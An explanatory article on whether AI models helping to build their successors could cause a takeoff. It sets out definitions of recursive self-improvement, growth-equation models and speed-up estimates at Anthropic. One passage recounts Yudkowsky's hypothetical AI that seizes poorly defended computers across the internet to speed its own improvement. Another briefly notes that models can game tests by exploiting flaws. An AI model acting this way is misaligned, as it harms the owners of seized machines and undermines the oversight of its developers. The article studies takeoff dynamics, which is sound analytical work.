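# Can AI models that help researchers build their successors cause a takeoff, and what shape would progress take?

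## What does it mean for models to help build their successors?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. People in the field call this AI R&D automation, a term that covers everything from a chatbot that fixes a researcher's code to a (so far hypothetical) system that designs, trains and tests its own replacement. It attracts attention because it could create a feedback loop in which a more capable model can do more research, and that research can produce a more capable model. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's institute for studying advanced AI, describes the loop in roughly those terms and adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

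### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that make them, and research scientists and research engineers do most of the technical work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two groups divide that work. It followed a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing power. Engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments from crashing, and build datasets and simulated environments. So far, models have taken over more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'.

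Building a new model starts with ideas about what to change. Models now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, according to the AI Security Institute, though people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the RAND think tank, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

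The next step is to turn the idea into code, and models now write most of it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* cites Anthropic's own figure that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic cautions that more code does not mean better code.

The model also needs a vast body of training text, which someone must collect, clean and filter. Developers use existing language models to judge and sort this data on a scale that no human staff could manage. They also have models write artificial training data, as Infobae's *Las 5 maneras en que la inteligencia artificial impulsa su propio desarrollo* (2025) reported. People still set priorities, including what the data should teach.

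Researchers test an idea in small experiments before they spend heavily on it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the daily routine as adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, and comparing the outputs. Agents (models that use tools and work through many steps without fresh instructions) suit this work well, at least where the researcher can specify a number to raise or lower. Scientists still decide what a surprising result means and whether to base the next model on it.

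The model then goes through a large training run, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous range of text. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* put the total cost of developing the best models in 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and forecast that it would rise to hundreds of millions or even billions. Models help repair the computing infrastructure and make it more efficient. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes algorithms and refines them over many rounds, has saved the company time, money and energy. People decide what to train and how much computation to use.

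After that run, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in simulated environments, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand of these environments, far more than he could have built alone. Models also grade many of the attempted solutions.

The last stage is evaluation. Models again grade much of the output, while people design the tests and decide what counts as an improvement. That decision is hard because a model can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

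The models' share of the work is large and growing. By August 2026 Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure in February was under 1%, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. The summary adds that AI now plays a substantial part in over 90% of Anthropic's research work, and that the company has recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model. Most of these numbers are the developers' own estimates.

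How much models can help build their successors depends partly on what kind of work AI research is. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats much of it as software engineering. If so, models that code well already have most of what they need. Some participants in the CSET workshop suspected instead that the tasks models do now are unusually easy to describe and check, and that success at them is little evidence of how models would do on the rest.

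### Compute and algorithms

"Compute" is the field's word for computation as a resource. Training compute goes into the large run that produces the model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says companies often use a large part of their total compute for this. The agents need compute too, since a model has to run on chips to write code. An assistant that writes an experiment's code in minutes may do little to speed up research, because the experiment itself still needs compute to run.

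A developer can get a better model by spending more compute or by spending it more cleverly. Algorithmic progress is the second route, getting the same ability from less computation or more ability from the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of ability requires, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Their illustration is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better methods cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. (The economists add that a fuller account would also cover practical abilities, and the way some methods pay off only at large scale.)

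The feedback loop runs mainly through algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps find further improvements. Models can also help design chips, for instance by laying out their components, but someone still has to manufacture the chips and supply the power.

### Assisted iteration and the closed loop

Suppose a researcher looking for a better way to train a model suspects that it could learn more from its own failed attempts. She asks an agent to write the code, test the idea on a small model and plot the results. After looking at the plots, she rejects two variants and asks for a larger test of the third. The agent may have put in nearly all the hours, but she chose the goal and judged the outcome. This is researcher-assisted iteration, which some writers call first-order self-improvement. In a closed loop, AI systems work without a researcher. They pick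 the problem, invent the method, decide whether the result is good enough and build it into a successor, which then takes over the same work.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested an important part of the closed version. They asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique that would match one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight, because this is an early result based on a comparison with a single human technique. Even matching that technique wouldn't have closed the loop, since people at Epoch picked the target and scored the attempts.

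Anthropic got a very different result on an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard reports that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while a group of agents came close to solving the problem over 800 cumulative hours. Here too, people had set the problem. The contrast with the earlier result suggests that agents' success varies a great deal between research questions, and a single figure for how automated AI research has become hides that variation.

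### Why "recursive self-improvement" misleads

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can involve a whole research system of agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no single system editing itself. That is closer to what happens at an AI company than the program rewriting its own code that the term suggests.

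A larger problem is that people disagree about what the term requires. In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists compared the definitions people use. Andrej Karpathy (a co-founder of OpenAI), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and users of the web forum LessWrong apply the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into making better models. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, require full autonomy, as does the AI Security Institute's primer.

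Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years under the loosest definition, but has not happened under the strictest. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute meant the version without human involvement. Karpathy uses the term for something already under way, so readers who learned it from him could find the statement confusing.

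Some authors also require the gains to persist. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as RSI only if the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. That would rule out many demonstrations. For example, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an AI system that modestly improved a mid-sized language model over four rounds of experiments. Those rounds would not qualify unless each improved model helped make its successor.

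So the term conflates feedback, autonomy and acceleration, though a process can have one without the others. AI systems could take over every research task, and progress could still slow down if each discovery is harder to find than the last. Feedback could also speed progress up considerably while people remain in charge. For technical purposes, Cunningham and colleagues drop the term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that would keep speeding up even if the supply of chips and human staff stopped growing.

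### Takeoff

The idea that such a process might run away goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". "Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it cannot make for itself. Good also assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas today's models work under people who choose the problems.

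In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human-level general intelligence to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. More recent writers use "fast" more loosely. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam applies it to a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. The assisted stage comes before Bostrom's starting point, so it is more useful to define a takeoff there as a period in which AI progress runs far faster than its earlier trend because AI is doing the research.

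Informed people disagree widely about whether one is near. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within the next year or two. Toner and colleagues met the whole range at their workshop and sorted it into four pictures:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing fraction of the research, the boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and the remaining obstacles fall quickly.
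- **Fizzle:** automation spreads in the same way, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and abilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** named after a rule about computer performance, this picture has the tasks that AI cannot do setting the pace for everything else.
- **Expanding pie:** each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central even if progress is very rapid.

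The workshop also found that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, since each camp can explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one camp could see a lack of general intelligence, while the other could see a software problem that better tools would soon fix.

A more moderate view of the assisted stage, between the explosion and the plateau, consists of three claims. First, researcher-assisted iteration does not by itself produce a fast takeoff, though it can noticeably speed up progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). This claim would fail if such gains kept multiplying while people still directed the work. Second, progress does not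 follow a steady exponential over the long run, because that would require the feedback to offset the rising difficulty of research exactly, year after year. Third, AI does not overtake the collective effort of human researchers during this stage. In Bostrom's terms, progress stays short of the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. This third claim is the most likely to become outdated, since the share of research at Anthropic led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

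## Why would the loop not follow a steady exponential?

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Several technologies have improved roughly this way for decades. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That exponential came from steadily growing inputs. When AI models help with AI research, the loop supplies its own input, so progress would not simply be a faster exponential.

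### Where ordinary exponentials come from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Moore's law needed ever more labour and capital to keep going. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. A larger field also loses a larger share of its effort to duplicated work and coordination. If the chip industry had frozen its staff and budgets in 1975, each doubling would probably have taken longer than the one before.

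The economist Charles Jones put these effects into an equation in 1995, and several recent models of AI takeoff start from it:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and captures duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much work done. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and captures rising difficulty. Good ideas run out faster when β is larger.

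Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. With a constant workforce, that rate falls as A rises. If the workforce grows by a constant percentage each year, the top and bottom of the fraction can grow at the same rate, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. For example, if λ/β is 1.5 and the workforce grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 6% a year for as long as the hiring continues. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, and it is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles once.

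This kind of exponential growth corrects itself. If a lucky run of discoveries pushes technology ahead of the workforce, the next ideas are harder to find than usual and growth slows. If technology falls behind, easy ideas pile up and growth recovers. Jones applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. As Ord explains, in Jones's account exponential population growth drives exponential growth in technology.

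### The growth exponent

Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If C is the compute that a developer devotes to research, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

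If software improves much faster than the supply of chips grows, C is close to constant, and so is everything in front of the last term. If we call that constant k, the rate of improvement is k × A^p, where the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. An exponent of 1 gives steady exponential growth. The extra AI labour raises the exponent by λ, and rising difficulty lowers it by β.

The shape of the curve depends on p. At p = 0, A grows linearly, and below 0 it grows more slowly than that. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At p = ½, for example, it grows with the square of time. At p = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that A passes every finite level before a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

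Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge because it requires λ and β to be exactly equal. λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way and β describes how fast ideas run out, and nothing obvious forces the two to match. p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. Whether r is above 1 for AI software is a hard empirical question.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 6 months. The percentage growth rate is k × A^(p−1), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

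| λ − β | p | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | 605 months |

Ten doublings are a gain of about a thousandfold. In the top row, the curve goes to infinity a little after month 46, so the formula puts every doubling from the twentieth onwards within about three months. In the bottom row, the second ten doublings take forty years.

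A small difference between λ and β matters much less over short periods. If λ − β is 0.02, ten doublings take 56 months, and if it is −0.02, they take 64. With noisy measurements, someone watching either curve would probably call it a steady exponential. So the knife-edge argument is about the long run, and it is compatible with several years of progress that looks regular on a chart.

Ord notes that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with the intelligence of each AI worker held fixed. Real developers would also make the workers smarter, so he treats the result as something of a lower bound on what a closed loop could do.

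### Fizzle or explode

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion less formally in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008. He argued that if a process capable of improving other processes is applied to itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for an extremely rapid explosion). He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely.

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Hard Takeoff* that the process driving improvement had stayed roughly the same in the past. Natural selection put constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, which improved linearly or somewhat faster. Human brains then worked on a growing pool of knowledge, which expanded roughly exponentially or faster, while the basic design of the brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrites its own way of thinking to follow neither pattern, because it would also be changing the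 process that drives improvement.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a friend who puts $10,000 into a bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the payments. His total income from the bond grows linearly. Using the payments to buy more bonds would make his wealth grow exponentially, but only if the interest rate stayed at 5%. For a self-improving AI, the equivalent of the interest rate rises with the system's capability, A, if p is above 1 and falls with it if p is below 1. For the rate to stay constant, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right pace, which Yudkowsky compared to flying through a keyhole. He also wrote of Moore's law that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers were doing the research.

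Jones's equation supports him, at least for a closed loop with fixed compute, but it gives much less support to the idea that the alternative to an explosion is a quick fizzle. At p = 0.8, the example above still produces a thousandfold gain in ten years, and growth keeps slowing but never stops. Progress also continues with much weaker feedback. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supposes that designing machines has the same steep diminishing returns as computer chess, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows like T × log(T), which is steady progress barely faster than a straight line, rather than an explosion.

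I think the whole debate confuses two outcomes that each require a narrow range of conditions, exactly exponential progress and progress at a moderate speed.

Very few values of p give the former, while a wide range gives the latter. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* made the related objection that even an exponential can have any growth rate, so its shape doesn't determine whether it is slow or fast. Ord thinks that if AI let researchers make ten years of progress at their old pace every year, the curve would keep its shape, but the speed alone could be dangerous.

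Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this, but he expected jumps, bottlenecks and sudden windfalls, and thought recursion would amplify even small irregularities. In one of his examples, an AI calculates that it needs fifty years to make its planned changes, then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. The extra computing power could tip it from slow improvement into an explosion, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. Another commenter, Phil, asked how someone who could not predict the trajectory could call smooth growth unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting an asteroid's path through it. This reply supports his claim that growth won't follow an exact exponential better than it supports his broader claim that progress won't happen on a human timescale, because the size of the keyhole for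 that broader claim depends on p and k, which he had declined to estimate.

In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the growth mathematics. He argued that in real economies, dozens of factors develop together and many speed each other up, yet total growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can get acceleration to infinity on paper by picking two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out diminishing returns. For a real explosion, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

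Hanson's alternative is a series of exponential stretches, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version, in which the move to an economy dominated by AI takes roughly a decade and another, faster stretch might follow within a year or two. It asks what justifies Hanson in extending the trend. Jones's equation suggests a partial answer, since steadily growing inputs produce exponential growth, but it also suggests when the pattern should fail. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population. Kremer modelled this as a hyperbola. More technology supported more people, who produced more technology, and over the very long run this made growth faster than exponential.

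### While people and chips supply the input

Yudkowsky's argument is about a closed loop. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. Phil pointed out that people would do the work of improving the AI until then, possibly for many years, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for parts even afterwards. His description fits researcher-assisted iteration fairly well, and the mathematics of that process differs from that of a closed loop.

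Suppose that a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research labour by s%, and a 1% increase in human labour raises it by (1 − s)%. The growth exponent p is then 1 + sλ − β, because only a fraction s of the research input feeds back. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a closed loop (s = 1) would have p = 1.2 and explode, but if s is one third, p is 0.8. If the research staff and the stock of chips each grow by 10% a year, technology would improve by about 15% a year without AI labour. With AI labour at s = 1/3, growth settles at about 30% a year, which is twice as fast but still exponential.

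In this example, the feedback can sustain exponential growth with constant staff and chips only once s reaches two thirds, or 1/r in general. Below that level, growth remains the self-correcting kind of exponential, at a higher rate. But s can rise as AI takes over more kinds of work, which raises the growth rate and bends the curve upwards. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen rapidly, which suggests that the division of labour is changing too quickly to treat s as a constant. That share doesn't measure s itself, because it counts tasks by who does most of the work.

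Growth in the supply of chips can have the same steadying effect, even with no people in the loop. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a closed loop on fixed compute slows down, as in the bottom row of the table. If compute instead grows by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by about 30% a year, and continues to do so as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. Steady exponential growth therefore doesn't require finely balanced parameters when outside inputs grow exponentially and the feedback is not too strong. It is doubtful as a long-run path in the assisted stage because both conditions would have to last: factories, power supplies and budgets would have to expand at a constant rate, and AI's share of the research would have to stop rising.

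### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

The formula k × A^p offers a stark choice, since every curve that beats an exponential also has a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the formula. He replaces it with a general function f(A), which gives the rate of improvement at each level of A. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), and adding up those times all the way to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

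t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. The sum is finite for f(A) = A^1.2 but infinite for f(A) = A × log(A), even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising in the second case too. Growth in that case is doubly exponential, which means A squares itself at regular intervals (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536). This is far faster than any exponential in the long run, but A remains finite on every date.

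Such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit a little from each other's findings. Ord admits that such functions fall in a narrow range, and that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once a model includes the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the loop takes.

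An early rise in the growth rate of AI ability does not necessarily mean that a singularity is approaching. Suppose some measure of ability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the usual formula, this would suggest hyperbolic growth towards a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in a year, but the curve would have no vertical asymptote.

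Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against each other. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Ord finds that switching to a logarithm can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but cannot remove an asymptote. Other changes of scale can remove one. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It could in principle go to infinity when a model became perfectly reliable at that kind of task, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

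### Where the curve stops fitting

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. A model with an asymptote is useful if it fits a large part of the climb, and something it leaves out takes over before the end. Ordinary exponentials have the same weakness. Adding a small damping term to the exponential equation gives:

rate of improvement = kA − kA²/K

This is logistic growth, an S-curve that levels off at the ceiling K. The ceiling barely slows growth at first. If it is a million times the starting level, A's growth rate falls by only about 1% over the first thirteen doublings. By the time A reaches half the ceiling, its growth rate has halved, and the curve then flattens quickly. A hyperbola can turn into an S-curve in the same way.

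Ord lists several possible ceilings on progress. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some problems would remain intractable. Progress could stall long before that, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data on things people rarely write down. The AI that starts the process might also have flaws that stop progress early. But an S-curve can still include an explosion if its ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above today's systems.

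The growth rate may also eventually stop rising, which would happen if each turn of the loop has a minimum length and improves A by a fixed percentage. Ord thinks this is quite plausible. In his sketch, progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. The two exponential phases would look steady to anyone living through them. Measurements from one phase would be little help in predicting when the next begins, because the curve's long-run behaviour depends on levels of A that nobody has yet reached. Ord therefore treats today's returns, whether strong or weak, as limited evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

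## Why does faster research work yield a smaller gain in progress?

Jones's equation takes the amount of research labour as an input. It doesn't specify how much labour a model adds by making some of a researcher's tasks faster, but the increase is usually much smaller than the speed-up on those tasks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an exercise the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as speed-ups of real training runs, because they depend heavily on how much room for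 improvement the starting code leaves. But even a 52-fold gain on this task wouldn't make the company's models improve 52 times faster, because researchers have other tasks and models also get better for reasons unrelated to researchers' speed.

### The tasks that stay slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job. If a fraction f of the original working time goes g times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

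speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/g)

Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80% of research time and does them ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now needs 20 hours for the tasks AI can't help with and 8 hours for the rest. The total is 28 hours, so research work goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up would rise only to 4.8. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

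Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once the company's models were producing much more code. Anthropic's staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every task in the same proportions as before. This is too strict when one kind of work can stand in for another. For example, a researcher with cheap code might test twenty variants of an idea when she would once have thought hard about which two to try. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains the extremes in a July 2026 note with shoes and spreads. A left shoe is useless without a right one, so σ is 0, while butter and margarine can largely replace each other, so σ is high. The general formula is:

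speed-up = [f × g^(σ−1) + 1 − f]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this formula is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^f. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and now codes eight times faster, but works no faster on anything else.

| σ | How coding relates to her other work | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | Hard to substitute | 2.2 |
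| 1 | Intermediate case | 2.8 |
| 2 | Easy to substitute | 4.5 |

So the same gain in coding speed could make progress a little under two times or more than four times as fast, depending on what quickly written code can replace.

### From research work to better models

Duplicated effort reduces the gain further. Jones's equation accounts for this by raising research labour to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a round number chosen for illustration and not a measurement, then 3.6 times as much research work makes algorithmic progress √3.6, or about 1.9, times as fast.

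The size of this penalty depends on how AI helps the researchers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, distinguishes a serial speed-up from a parallel one. A fourfold serial speed-up is as useful to a company as having its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, without AI help. A fourfold parallel speed-up is as useful as having four times as many similar employees, which is much less useful. A λ of 0.5 therefore suits AI that acts like extra staff, but is probably too harsh for AI that makes each person faster.

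Greenblatt also warns against confusing either quantity with the share of work that AI does. AI could do 90% of the work and still be far less useful than a tenfold serial speed-up. People may spend a lot of time working out what to tell the AI, and it's unclear how to count that time when measuring AI's share.

Finally, developers improve their models by training on more compute each year. If half of all progress used to come from growth in compute, and that growth hasn't changed, then total progress in the illustration speeds up to ½ + ½ × 1.9, or about 1.4 times the old rate. A tenfold gain on four fifths of the tasks therefore makes models improve about 40% faster.

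To double the total rate of progress, algorithmic progress would have to triple, because the compute half would still contribute only its old amount. At λ = 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the research work. By Amdahl's law, AI would then have to speed up almost 99% of the work tenfold. Speeding up only the original 80% would not be enough, because even an unlimited speedup there can't bring more than a fivefold gain.

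### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.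 Respondents to a separate survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of past gaps between perceived and actual gains.

Greenblatt considers a fourfold serial speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely. His best guess, which he holds with low confidence, is about 1.55 times. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he believed the fourfold figure, his median forecast for the automation of coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away.

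Kwa instead starts from the volume of code, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits the research. At σ = 1, eight times as much code implies a research speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

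Changing σ hardly changes this answer. Kwa's eightfold figure is for total output, which depends on how researchers reallocate their time as well as on how fast they code. At σ = 0.5, they would move time away from coding as it got faster. They would spend only 17% of their time on it, so they would have to code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The freed hours would give a research speed-up of 2.75. At σ = 2, they would spend 83% of their time on code and would need to be only 4.8 times faster at it, for a research speed-up of 2.9. At σ = 0, an eightfold rise would be impossible, since researchers would have no use for more than twice the old amount of code. If most of the new code is useful, Anthropic's figure is therefore evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck argument.

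Much of the extra code may not be useful. Kwa gets a lower range, about 2.3 to 2.7, when he assumes AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. Models may also use more lines to do the same job. A METR trial in early 2025 estimated that developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold figure by the trial's middle estimate, 1.83, lowers Kwa's result to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because models were already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output still went from 2.5 times the baseline then to 8 times by mid-2026.

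Researchers could also be writing code they would never have bothered with before. At METR, Kwa says, people now build web pages to display a project's task list, or redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to its coding tool were small fixes of the kind people usually put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the job as four years of research labour would greatly exaggerate its value. Some people may also write more code because they enjoy doing it with AI.

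After weighing these problems, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone speed up research by a factor of about 2.5. AI help with other work would raise that figure. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a speed-up above 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give a research speed-up of about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. Most of the gap between Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates could therefore depend on how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could investigate with its internal data.

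Greenblatt uses his own formula to convert research speed-up into progress speed-up. He estimates that algorithmic progress rises with serial speed-up to the power 0.55 and with experiment compute to the power 0.45. Unlike the λ in the illustration, the 0.55 exponent reflects faster researchers' continued need for compute to run experiments, and it leaves out the penalty for parallel work. He attributes about two thirds of total progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The table applies his formula to each estimate, with compute growing as before.

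| Research speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 (needed to double the total) | 2.5 | 2 |

The last row is sensitive to the exponent. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range the research speed-up needed to double the pace of total progress falls from about 21 times to 3.7 times. He estimates that it is around 8 times in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic has claimed that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be a speed-up of about 40 times if the staff poll is the starting point. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe, because under his formula a speed-up that large would make total progress more than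 five times as fast.

The gap between self-reported gains and measured progress has since widened. In October 2026, Anthropic staff put their gain from AI at around twelvefold, while the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR gave the twelvefold figure very little weight, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

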